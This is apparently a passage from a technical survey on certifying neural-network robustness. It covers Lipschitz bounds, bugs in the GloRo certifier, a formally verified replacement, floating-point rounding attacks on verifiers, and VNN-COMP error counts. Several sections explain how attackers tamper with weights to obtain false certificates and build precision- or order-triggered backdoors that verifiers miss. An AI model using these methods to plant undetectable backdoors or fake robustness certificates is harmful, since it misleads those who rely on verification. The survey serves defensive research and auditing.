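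Dot-product attention, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input, has no global Lipschitz constant. Any single number used for it in the formula is too small for some inputs, because the layer computes each part's weight from products of its inputs. In a simplified attention layer with three one-number inputs, a, s and −s, the output for a is a weighted average of all three, with weights proportional to the exponential of a times each number. At a = 0 the weights are equal and the output is 0. A small change in a then changes the output by (2s² + 1)/3 times as much. This factor is 67 when s is 10 and 6,667 when s is 100.

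Restricting the inputs to a fixed range, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, gives a finite constant, but it may be too large for useful certificates. Replacing the products with squared distances also gives attention a Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues point out that the known bound gets worse as the input gets longer. They know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

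### Constants estimated from sampled gradients

Another approach is to measure the gradient, the local rate of change, at many random points near the input and use the largest value found. This often gives a much smaller constant than multiplying the layers' norms, because it covers only the network's behaviour near one input. But random points can miss a steep region.

Suppose a network has one input and the gap between its top two scores is 0.8. As the input increases, the gap shrinks at a rate of 0.1, except between distances of 0.3 and 0.3001, where the rate is 10,000. The gap falls to zero inside this strip, so the true radius is just over 0.3. A program that measures the gradient at 1,000 random points within a distance of 1 on either side has about a 95% chance of missing the strip. If it does, it will wrongly certify that the answer cannot change within that distance.

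Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced a more elaborate version of this approach, the CLEVER score, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). Their program takes the largest gradient from each of many batches of random points, fits a probability distribution to these maxima, and uses the estimated upper end of the distribution as the local constant. The fit can allow for gradients somewhat larger than any in the sample, but it cannot account for a strip that every batch missed. The score estimates a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

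Ian Goodfellow objected that such an estimate is not a lower bound. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), he argued that the score fails on networks with masked gradients. For example, if a network rounds its input, nearly every sampled gradient is zero, and the score indicates high robustness even if moving the input to the next rounding level changes the answer.

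CLEVER's designers responded later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They proposed replacing the gradient of a rounding step or similar transformation with that of a smooth substitute, a technique attackers already used against masked gradients, and tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. They also derived a guarantee for twice-differentiable networks, but again estimated its value from samples. The substitute gradient answers Goodfellow's example when the evaluator knows which step masks the gradient, but not his more general objection, because CLEVER still relies on finite samples. CLEVER scores can therefore help compare networks but do not certify their robustness.

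### Flaws in the GloRo program

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced globally robust networks, or GloRo, in 2021. A GloRo network has an extra output that means "not certified". This output's score is the highest that any competing label could reach, relative to the top label, within the chosen radius. If it exceeds the top label's score, the network does not certify its answer. The program computes the necessary Lipschitz constants by power iteration.

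In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that the published GloRo program could issue false certificates for reasons beyond the usual weakness of power iteration. One bug was in the step that rescales the vector to length 1 after each update. To avoid dividing by zero, the program divides by the vector's length plus 10⁻⁹. If a layer has very small weights, the length can be far below 10⁻⁹, which makes the rescaled vector much too short and the estimate too low. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the program computed a constant of about 0.0000094, roughly 6% below the true value.

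To show how much damage the bug could do, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the MNIST digits, without trying to make it robust. It classified 98.45% of the test images correctly. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel out, so the network's behaviour and its true Lipschitz constant stay essentially the same. But the small weights triggered the bug, which made the program's estimate of the constant far too low.

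At an l2 radius of 1.58, the program reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and certified, which is nearly every image the network classified correctly. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so at least 86.82% of the test set had false certificates. Brau and colleagues cite this result but, contrary to the original figures, say that more images had adversarial examples than were certified.

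An attacker could exploit the bug by publishing a network that appears both accurate and certifiably robust. Anyone who checked it with the GloRo program would get the false figures. Tobler and colleagues add that an attacker who only chooses the initial weights can cause false certificates even if someone else then trains the network for robustness.

The program also mishandled ties, even when it had the correct constant. When looking for the strongest competitor, it excluded every label whose score equalled the top score, rather than only the top label. If all the scores were equal, no competitor remained, and the program certified the answer at any radius, even though such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary, where no positive radius is valid. An attacker who knows the network's weights can search for an input that makes every score zero. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that this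 attack works on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

The program also made rounding errors in its own arithmetic. In a network with two weights of about 10⁻³⁸ and −10⁻³⁸, it rounded the constant to zero and certified every input at every radius. Tobler and colleagues reported the rescaling and tie bugs to the developers. They treated the rounding problem as an inevitable result of using floating-point numbers.

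### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The programmer states what each part of the program must do, and Dafny checks a proof that the code does it for every possible input. The central requirement here is that the program outputs "certified" only if no input within the chosen radius would receive a different label. A theorem on paper about the method would not have ruled out the GloRo bugs, because they were in the code.

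The program first computes upper bounds on the layers' constants, once per network. It computes a separate bound for each pair of labels instead of using √2L for all of them. Each pair's bound is the product of the norms of all layers but the last, multiplied by the length of the difference between the two labels' weights in the last layer. This is never larger than √2 times the product of all the norms, and it is often smaller. The program then certifies an answer if the top score exceeds every other score by more than that pair's bound times the radius. This takes about 8 milliseconds per image, including reading and printing.

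The first stage uses Gram iteration. Repeated squaring would make the matrix's entries enormous, so at each step the program divides the matrix by an upper bound on its Frobenius norm and truncates the result to 16 decimal places. It then computes how much the truncation could have lowered the norm and adds that amount to the bound. For square roots, it uses a method that approaches the root from above. All calculations use exact fractions, which avoids the rounding problem in the GloRo program. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts, including that the Frobenius norm is at least as large as the largest singular value.

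The table compares the two programs on networks trained with the GloRo method. The columns for certified images include images the network misclassified.

| Test set | l2 radius | Certified by the verified program (%) | Certified by GloRo (%) | Correct and certified by the verified program (%) | Time to bound the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.76 | 95.40 | 17 minutes |
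| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 83.70 | 79.54 | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 46.42 | 35.95 | 19 hours |

The largest difference is 0.30 percentage points, or 30 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. If GloRo certified every image that the verified program did, at most 30 of its certificates for these images could be false, apart from errors caused by rounding when the network runs. Some of those 30 may also be valid, since Gram iteration slightly overestimates the constants. The bugs therefore matter most when someone can tamper with the weights or choose the inputs, and these results are no evidence that the bugs greatly inflated published scores.

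The verified program accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without offsets, which limits accuracy on harder images. Its CIFAR-10 network classifies 57.7% of unchanged images correctly. Tobler and colleagues cite an unverified result in which a more advanced network classifies 78.1% of images correctly with certification at the same radius.

Murray has since removed most of the delay. His version of Gram iteration multiplies matrices in ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, computes a limit on the rounding error of each product, and adds this limit to the bound. It can use MMᵀ instead of MᵀM when MMᵀ is smaller, since both have the same largest singular value. The CIFAR-10 calculation takes 19.5 seconds on a laptop, and its bounds agree with the exact calculation to about ten significant digits. Murray proved in Rocq, another proof-checking system, that the procedure never underestimates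 a norm. The proof doesn't cover the Python program that carries out the procedure, so a programming error of the sort found in GloRo remains possible.

### LipNeXt and constants assumed from the design

Some designs avoid computing a Lipschitz constant by making every layer orthogonal and using L = 1 in the certificate. This is valid only if the trained layers have norms of at most 1. One early method adds a training penalty that pulls each matrix towards orthogonality. Brau and colleagues note that the resulting matrices are only approximately orthogonal, so their norms can be slightly above 1.

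A certificate can remain safe even when it relies on an approximation. One common correction replaces a matrix W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), where I is the identity matrix. This changes each singular value s to (3s − s³)/2, which is never above 1 when s is between 0 and 2. A singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one correction and 0.995 after two. Stopping early leaves the norm below 1, so a certificate that assumes a norm of 1 is conservative.

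*LipNeXt* describes networks with up to two billion parameters whose main matrices are meant to stay orthogonal throughout training. Each update multiplies a matrix by the exponential of another matrix, A, which would preserve orthogonality exactly if the program computed the exponential in full. To save time, the program uses only the first few terms of the exponential's series when A is small. After each pass through the training data, it replaces the weights with the nearest orthogonal matrix to remove the accumulated error.

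The shortened series probably does little harm. The shortest version, I + A + A²/2, can stretch a vector slightly, but the program uses it only when the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05. If A has the antisymmetric form the method requires, each update stretches a vector by less than one part in five million. Even 10,000 updates without a correction would stretch it by at most about 0.2%. The longer versions of the series shrink vectors slightly.

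The effect of reduced precision is harder to assess. LipNeXt's training uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory and time but keeps only about eight significant binary digits. Rounding to this format can change a number by up to 0.4%. Brau and colleagues warned in 2026 that the validity of LipNeXt's constant therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout the process, from training to final certification, but they did not present an example of a false certificate.

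*LipNeXt* does not report the measured norms of the finished matrices or a check for rounding errors in its certificates. It reports that leaving out the periodic correction lowers certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 72.3% at a radius of 36/255. That comparison shows the correction helps performance, but it cannot show whether L is 1, because both accuracies were calculated on that assumption.

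Any effect would depend on how far the norms exceed 1. If each of the 32 blocks stretched vectors by up to 0.1%, the constant of the whole network could be as high as 1.033, and a reported radius of 1 would be safe only up to about 0.97. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1 would change only for images whose reported radius was between 1 and 1.033. Gram iteration could settle this part of the question by bounding the norm of each matrix. The one-billion-parameter version consists mainly of 64 matrices of size 4,096 by 4,096, and Gram iteration would need to bound each one only once, after training. Dividing by the product of these bounds, instead of by 1, would account for any loss of orthogonality in the stored weights.

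## Rounding errors in verifiers and deployed networks

The doubt about LipNeXt's arithmetic is one case of a general problem. Most verifiers model a network as computing with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation. Researchers have used this difference to obtain false certificates from complete verifiers, bound propagation and Lipschitz certifiers. On honestly trained networks, rounding errors are usually far too small to matter at standard radii, but someone who controls the weights can make them large enough that certificates for ordinary images are false.

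### One sum, two answers

The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 significant binary digits of each number. Around 100,000,000 it can represent only multiples of 8, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. In this format,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits and gives 1 in either order.

Each layer of a network sums many products, and the order of addition can depend on the processor, the software library and even the number of images in a batch. The same weights can therefore produce slightly different scores on different machines. A proof over real numbers applies to the exact scores, which may not match the scores computed on any of these machines.

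Murray points out that rounding in either the verifier or the deployed network can invalidate a certificate. The verifier may round in the wrong direction and report too large a radius, as the GloRo program did when it rounded a Lipschitz constant to zero. The deployed network may give an answer that the same network would not give in exact arithmetic.

Slack in a certificate can keep it true despite rounding errors in the verifier or the deployed network, just as it can hide a programming mistake. An attacker therefore needs either an input for which the winning label's lead is almost zero somewhere in the certified region or a network with unusually large rounding errors.

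### The attacks of 2020 to 2022

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for inputs with almost no lead. Their target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that translates the question into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. They trained two networks for robustness in the normal way, and the attacker could choose only the images. The attack has three steps:

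1. Darken a certified test image until MIPVerify only just certifies it. Reducing the brightness by another ten-millionth would lose the certificate.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brings a competing label closest to winning.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to small patches of the result, and keep those that reduce the lead, until rounding changes the answer.

Jia and Rinard tried this attack on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, with five ways of computing convolutions in the PyTorch library. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. It succeeded most often against Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, in 32 of 64 cases. Many attempts failed because MIPVerify ran out of time before the attack found an image close enough to the edge.

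The attack with darkened images failed against CROWN, a verifier based on bound propagation. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds could not establish such a narrow lead. Jia and Rinard then let the attacker design the network as well. In their design, one label's score comes from a ReLU unit that stays at zero for every permitted input in exact arithmetic, but comes as close as possible to switching on. The other label has a constant score of 0.0000001. CROWN proves that the constant score is always higher, but when the network runs, rounding can switch the unit on and raise its score above the constant. This attack succeeded on all five implementations. Adding a layer that multiplies both scores by ten million would make their size look ordinary.

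Zombori and colleagues (2021) also built networks to mislead a complete verifier, but they exploited rounding inside the verifier's MILP solver. Each network contained a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the network's answer when a trigger appears in the input, yet the verifier reported the network as robust. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) later tried one of these networks on several verifiers in *No Soundness in the Real World*. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which rely on numerical optimisation, missed the backdoor, but CROWN-based verifiers running in 64-bit arithmetic found it.

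Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, searched for counterexamples just inside the certified radius of natural test images, without darkening the images or using specially built networks. Under their weak threat model, a counterexample counts if its distance from the original image, computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, is within the radius. Under their strong model, a guaranteed upper bound on the exact distance must be within the radius. Only a success under the strong model strictly disproves a certificate, because the weak model can accept an image that lies slightly outside the radius.

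Linear classifiers are easy to attack because their radius formula is exact, so any upward rounding produces a radius that is too large. On random linear classifiers, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time under the weak model and about 5% under the strong one. Jin and colleagues attribute the 50% to rounding, which goes up about half the time. They also trained 45 linear support vector machines (SVMs), each to distinguish two MNIST digits. The highest success rate was 23.24% under the weak model and 0.16% under the strong one, and the attack succeeded on only 11 of the 45 SVMs under the strong model. In one weak-model example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the successful change had a computed length of 333.6087764918924.

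For neural networks, Jin and colleagues used only the weak model. They moved each image in steps of 0.00001 until the network's classification changed, then checked whether a verifier would still certify the network as robust at that distance. On a network with a single hidden unit, β-CROWN wrongly did so in 53 of 2,078 cases (2.6%). A verifier based on a MILP solver wrongly certified 15.83% of cases on an ordinary network with 100 hidden units and 60.76% on one whose hidden weights they had forced to be positive. They also attacked randomized smoothing, but Voráček and Hein disputed those results.

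These rates measure how often a verifier fails when someone chooses the radius to match a known adversarial example. Papers report certified accuracy at a radius chosen in advance, such as 8/255, and the rates don't show how often a verifier fails in that case.

### Ordinary networks and altered ones

Murray tested the certifier that Tobler and colleagues had verified in Dafny, using radii chosen in advance. This certifier makes no rounding errors of its own, so only rounding in the network could falsify its certificates. Lipschitz certificates usually have plenty of slack, so it was not obvious that rounding would falsify any.

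An initial search over any input and any radius quickly found 30 counterexamples for each of the three networks that Tobler and colleagues had used. Their radii were between 0.00000004 and 0.000002, rising to between 0.0004 and 0.009 with 16-bit arithmetic. Murray then used projected gradient descent to search around every certified test image, at the standard radii from Tobler and colleagues' tests, for a second image with a different answer in 32-bit arithmetic. This search found none.

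Finally, Murray altered the MNIST network by adding 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. But 32-bit numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes much of the detail in the hidden values. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 images at a radius of 0.3, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. After similar changes to the other two networks, Murray refuted 204 and 370 certificates.

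| Attack | Target | What the attacker controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Rinard | MIPVerify | Image | 82 of 320 cases |
| Jia and Rinard | CROWN | Network and input | All five implementations |
| Zombori and colleagues | MIPVerify | Network and input | Backdoor missed |
| Jin and colleagues | Exact radius of linear SVMs | Change to a test image | Up to 23.24% (weak), 0.16% (strong) |
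| Jin and colleagues | MILP verifier, ordinary network | Change to a test image, and the radius | 15.83% (weak) |
| Murray | Verified Lipschitz certifier | Change to a test image | None found at standard radii |
| Murray | Verified Lipschitz certifier | Network biases and change to a test image | 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of certificates |

For honestly trained networks, rounding can produce a false certificate only when an input is almost exactly on the edge of being certifiable. If the smallest leads of certified images were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and rounding could change a lead by up to a millionth, about one certified image in a million would be at risk. Published certified accuracies are usually measured on 10,000 images or fewer, so rounding is unlikely to have changed them noticeably. Murray's search supports this conclusion for three fairly small networks, although it could have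 missed some counterexamples.

Jia and Rinard take a stricter view, arguing that a verifier that ignores floating-point arithmetic gives no guarantee against a malicious user, who can search for the rare borderline inputs. This is logically correct, but the attacker gains little if the network has not been tampered with. The darkened images probably have true radii only very slightly below the certified ones, and an attacker could usually do as well by making a slightly larger change. The objection is much stronger when the attacker supplies the network, because altered weights or biases can make certificates false even for images that nobody specially chose.

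### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact output of the network, even though the verifier computes with rounded numbers. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network could produce, given the number format, hardware, software and order of operations in use. If the order varies from run to run, the bounds must cover all possible results.

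A verifier can compute the sum with 100,000,000 using interval arithmetic, rounding the lower end of every range down and the upper end up. If it adds 100,000,000 and 1 first, it gets a range from 100,000,000 to 100,000,008. Subtracting 100,000,000 leaves a range from 0 to 8, which contains both possible answers, 0 and 1. If it subtracts first, every step is exact and the range contains only 1. This range is theoretically sound because the exact answer is 1, but it misses the 0 that another machine would compute by adding first.

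Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound when the verifier uses the same fixed order of operations, number format and rounding as the deployed network. If the deployed network may use any order, a verifier that picks one arbitrarily has no such guarantee. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't fix this, because it doesn't always give the lowest possible result. They suspect that finding the order that does is NP-hard.

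They then built backdoors that respond to the computing environment instead of the input. One contains the sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, which gives 0 in 32-bit and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Other parts of the network use this result as a switch. One version classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, while another was accurate only in 32-bit arithmetic.

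Three further backdoors depend on the order in which a machine adds numbers. The hardest to detect adds 512 ones, then adds a large number ω (16,777,216 in 32-bit arithmetic), and then subtracts ω. Adding from left to right gives 512, but if the machine starts with ω, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the first 100 MNIST test images. The table shows how many of the resulting ten configurations failed to detect each backdoor, and in how many of eight computing environments an order-based backdoor became active. The eight environments were all the combinations of two software libraries, two types of processor and batches of one or ten images.

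| Backdoor | Configurations that missed it (of 10) | Environments that activated it (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 10 | Active at the chosen precision |
| Order, easy to detect | 0 | 5 |
| Order, harder | 6 | 1 |
| Order, hardest | 10 | 0 |

No tested verifier was practically sound by this definition. The hardest order-based backdoor is the weakest evidence of actual danger, because it never became active in the environments that Szász and colleagues tried. The precision backdoor did change the network's behaviour, but a user who verifies and runs a network at the same precision would avoid it. The harder order-based backdoor is more troubling, because six configurations missed it and it became active on a graphics processor when the Flux library processed one image at a time. The same setup behaved normally with ten images at a time.

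Malicious designers built all these networks. Honest training is unlikely to produce a weight of 16,777,216 next to a weight of 1, and a user could refuse networks with such weights. This check would not be enough on its own. Jia and Rinard point out that an attacker can spread a large factor over several layers that each multiply by only 10.

The distinction also applies to α,β-CROWN, which produced the narrow intervals around true robust accuracy given earlier for Kaulen's networks. Szász and colleagues class CROWN-family verifiers as theoretically sound, but Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the tools that assume exact arithmetic both in their own calculations and in the network. If Murray is right, α,β-CROWN has no proven protection against rounding in either place, though its results for those networks may all still be correct.

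### Compilers that change predictions

Before deploying a network, developers often use a compiler to speed it up by merging and reordering its operations. In exact arithmetic, the original and compiled networks should give identical results. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProCerDCL*, measured how often the two networks' predictions differ. They tested ordinary image classifiers that had no deterministic robustness certificates, so the study is only indirect evidence about certified networks. It does show how far a compiled network can depart from the one a verifier would have examined.

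They compiled networks with TorchInductor and TensorRT and compared them with the originals on 21 combinations of network and dataset, using 20 images for each. Around each image they drew random changes within an l2 ball and tested whether the original and compiled networks disagreed on more than 0.1% of them. They concluded that the disagreement rate was at most 0.1% in 817 of the 840 tests and above 0.1% in 4. The other 19 tests were inconclusive. The median disagreement rate was 0.041% for TorchInductor and 0.0066% for TensorRT.

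These results do not show that a robustness certificate would survive compilation, because a certificate must hold for every input in its region and random tests can miss rare exceptions. They also don't show that compilation usually breaks certificates, because the balls were large enough for random noise to produce inputs where the original network was close to changing its prediction. About half of the disagreements occurred at inputs where its prediction had already changed. Rounding differences alone would be less likely to matter in a region certified with some slack.

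Compiler faults had a much larger effect. One version of the Torch-TensorRT converter replaced smooth interpolation between pixels with the value of the nearest pixel, which changed 52 of 10,000 predictions on unchanged images. On randomly changed images, the faulty and original networks disagreed 6.5% of the time. Another fault caused a vision transformer running in 16-bit arithmetic to compute a layer incorrectly, which changed 1,942 of 10,000 predictions. Correcting or avoiding the faults reduced the number of changed predictions from 52 to 0 and from 1,942 to 3. No allowance for rounding would cover errors like these, because the compiled network performed a different calculation from the original.

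Comparing the two versions on a test set exposes both faults, but it can miss smaller ones. When Li and colleagues deliberately changed one layer's weights by 2%, none of 1,000 predictions on unaltered images differed. Testing on randomly altered images revealed more, as the share on which only the compiled network changed its original answer rose from 0.025% to 0.038%.

### Intervals, exact solvers and whole numbers

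Subtracting a small safety margin, for example by verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, would defeat many of the attacks on networks that were not designed to fool the verifier. It would not restore a guarantee, because no fixed margin is safe for every network. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with weights and inputs so extreme that the rounding error in its radius reached about 1,000.

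Interval arithmetic adapts the margin to each calculation. With three decimal digits, a program stores 1/3 as the range from 0.333 to 0.334. Every later operation widens the range just enough to contain the exact result, and the program reports the lower end of the final range as the certified radius. When Jin and colleagues computed the radii of random linear classifiers this way, the success rate of their attack fell to zero under both threat models. They demonstrated the repair only for linear classifiers, and in deep networks the extra width added at each step accumulates.

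Complete verifiers could use a MILP solver that works with exact fractions, but Jia and Rinard see three obstacles: the solver would probably be too slow, the steps that prepare its constraints would also have to be exact, and the result would apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which no common library provides. A more practical option is a solver that rounds every bound in the safe direction and accounts for rounding in the deployed network. Murray reports that published tests of one such tool, FMIPVerify, have used only MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. Other researchers translate a network into a C program and apply general software verifiers that support floating-point arithmetic. Their benchmark includes networks with up to 170,000 parameters, but the verifiers solve few of its cases.

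Another approach changes the network so that rounding errors don't affect its output. Suppose all weights and values passed between layers are multiples of 1/16. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of 1/256. If the total rounding error is below 1/512, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact sum, whatever the order of addition. Networks that use only whole numbers also compute exact sums, as long as no total becomes too large for the number format.

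Jia and Rinard recommend this approach because the verifier and the deployed network can then perform the same exact calculation, so verification can be both sound and complete. However, developers have to train the network to work with coarse values, and when Jia and Rinard wrote, there was far less research on robust training for such networks than for ordinary ones. The verifier also has to examine the final whole-number network, not the original.

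### Lipschitz certificates for floating-point networks

A network running in floating-point arithmetic has no Lipschitz constant in the usual sense. Rounding can make its output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical, so the ratio of output change to input change has no useful limit. Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding separately. The certifier approves an input x at radius ε only if, for every competing label,

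computed lead at x − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the exact lead, E₁ limits the effect of rounding on the lead at x, and E₂ limits it at every other input within ε. The exact lead at x is at least the computed lead minus E₁. Moving to another input reduces the exact lead by at most Lε, and running the network there reduces the computed lead by at most another E₂. If the computed lead is 0.80 and Lε is 0.75, an ordinary certifier approves the input. With error limits of 0.03 each, the result is −0.01 and Murray's certifier refuses.

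The certifier finds these limits layer by layer. Suppose the values entering a layer with weights W have a total length of at most r and already contain an error of at most D. Leaving out small terms and the effect of the offsets, the new error is at most about

‖W‖D + nu‖|W|‖r,

where n is the number of inputs to each unit, |W| is W without its minus signs, and u is about 0.00000006 in 32-bit arithmetic. The first term is the old error magnified by the layer, and the second is the new rounding error. A separate check ensures that no value exceeds the largest number the format can hold.

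This limit holds for any order of addition, so it addresses part of the problem that Szász and colleagues identified. Their hardest order-based backdoor uses a sum of 514 terms whose exact value is 512. The underlying error rule allows for an error of about 1,028 in that sum, so a certifier using the rule could not rely on the result. Murray did not test that network, but the new certifier rejected every false certificate found in the earlier searches, including all those for the altered networks.

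The table shows how accounting for rounding reduces the percentage of test images that are both correctly classified and certified. EMNIST is a larger collection of handwritten characters. The "Worst-case limits" results use the calculation above. The "With measurements" results also use a run of the network in 64-bit arithmetic on each input, which allows tighter error limits. GPUPoly, part of the ERAN verification software, uses sloping-line bounds.

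| Test set | l2 radius | Murray, rounding ignored | Murray, worst-case limits | Murray, with measurements | GPUPoly, rounding ignored | GPUPoly, 32-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
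| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

The comparison favours GPUPoly because it had to certify only an l-infinity region that fits inside the l2 ball, and because Murray's modified version of it leaves out some of the 32-bit rounding. GPUPoly still loses most of its certificates on three of the five networks, because it adds an error term to each product and these terms grow through the layers. GPUPoly's unmodified 32-bit mode certified 90.46% of MNIST images but at most 0.02% on the other test sets. Murray's certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, compared with 92 to 547 for the modified GPUPoly on a graphics processor.

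The worst-case limits lower certified accuracy substantially on CIFAR-10 because its images are large compared with the certified radius. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the network, while the allowance for an attacker, Lε, grows with the radius. The average length of a CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times the radius. For the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers, the ratio is only 35, and the limits lower certified accuracy by less than one percentage point.

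Precision has an even larger effect. Murray's certifier loses no certificates to rounding in 64-bit arithmetic, but it certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. It rejects any network in which nu reaches 1 in any layer, which happens at 2,048 inputs per unit in the 16-bit format Murray tested. The limit would be only 256 in bfloat16, the format used to train LipNeXt, whose main matrices have 4,096 inputs. Many processors avoid much of this error by multiplying 16-bit numbers but adding the products in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray's theory does not yet cover that combination, merged operations, or code written for particular hardware. The certifier also works only on fully connected ReLU networks.

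## Software bugs in verifiers and how they are caught

Programming mistakes unrelated to rounding can also make a verifier issue false certificates. The main public record of them comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), whose organisers run verifiers from different research groups on the same cases every year. In 2026, they counted 1,135 incorrect or unsupported answers in the main track. An unfinished program called Agate gave 955 of them, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one. The count includes both false proofs and counterexamples that failed a check, but it misses any false proof that no other verifier could refute.

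### Why false proofs go unnoticed

When a verifier wrongly reports a proof, the error is harder to catch than a false counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on the input that the verifier has to produce. For a proof, the verifier normally outputs only a single word, and someone has to find a counterexample to show that the result is wrong. People mostly need verifiers for cases where attacks have already failed to find one.

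Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoundnessBench* that the usual test collections have no known answers for their hardest cases, so the competition compares verifiers with one another. This works only when at least two verifiers reach an answer. Kaulen's 60 cases from networks trained for certification include at least two that only α,β-CROWN settled, after 298 and 481 seconds, so nothing in the results confirms or contradicts those two proofs.

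In the 2023 competition, another verifier, Marabou, reported every case in the benchmark for vision transformers as proved, and no participant had a counterexample to any of them. Zhou and colleagues report that these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

### How the competition scores an answer

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect answer loses 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" scores zero. One error therefore cancels 15 correct answers, and guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16. When verifiers disagree, the one that claims a counterexample must show that it is valid. If it is, the organisers count any proof of the same case as incorrect. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP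 2025)*, give the same rules for the previous year.

The organisers then convert each verifier's points on a benchmark into a score. The best verifier gets 100 and any verifier with a negative total gets zero, so once a verifier has lost all its points on a benchmark, further errors there don't lower its score.

The check on counterexamples changed in 2026. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that broke the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, to allow for rounding. This effectively enlarged the region that the verifier had to cover. For example, the linear classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6 keeps its answer at (1, 1) for l-infinity changes of up to 0.1428, because the lowest score in that region is 1 − 7 × 0.1428 = 0.0004, which is still positive. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, an attacker could lower both coordinates by 0.1429 and reach a score of −0.0003. The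 organisers would then have had to accept both a correct proof and a counterexample to it.

Under the new rule, a counterexample's input must lie inside the region, with no tolerance. The organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment and check the output scores. If these violate the property, the counterexample is correct and refutes any proof of the same case. If they fall short of violating it by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets its 10 points, but its counterexample can't be used to refute another verifier's proof.

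For example, with a limit of 0.14285, the lowest score is 0.00005. A verifier that proves the property and one that reports this corner of the region as a counterexample would both receive 10 points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that whether a counterexample very close to a boundary passes may still depend on the software that runs the network.

### The errors counted in 2026

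The table shows the eight verifiers with errors in the main track, which had 3,373 cases. Five others had no errors: Vibecheck, PyRAT, Bright, NNV and n2v.

| Verifier | Correct answers | Incorrect or unsupported | Where the errors occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 661 in sentence classification, the rest in 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 86 in sentence classification, 8 in SoundnessBench |
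| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 54 in sentence classification, 4 in three other benchmarks |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 7 in distribution shift, 3 in aircraft collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |

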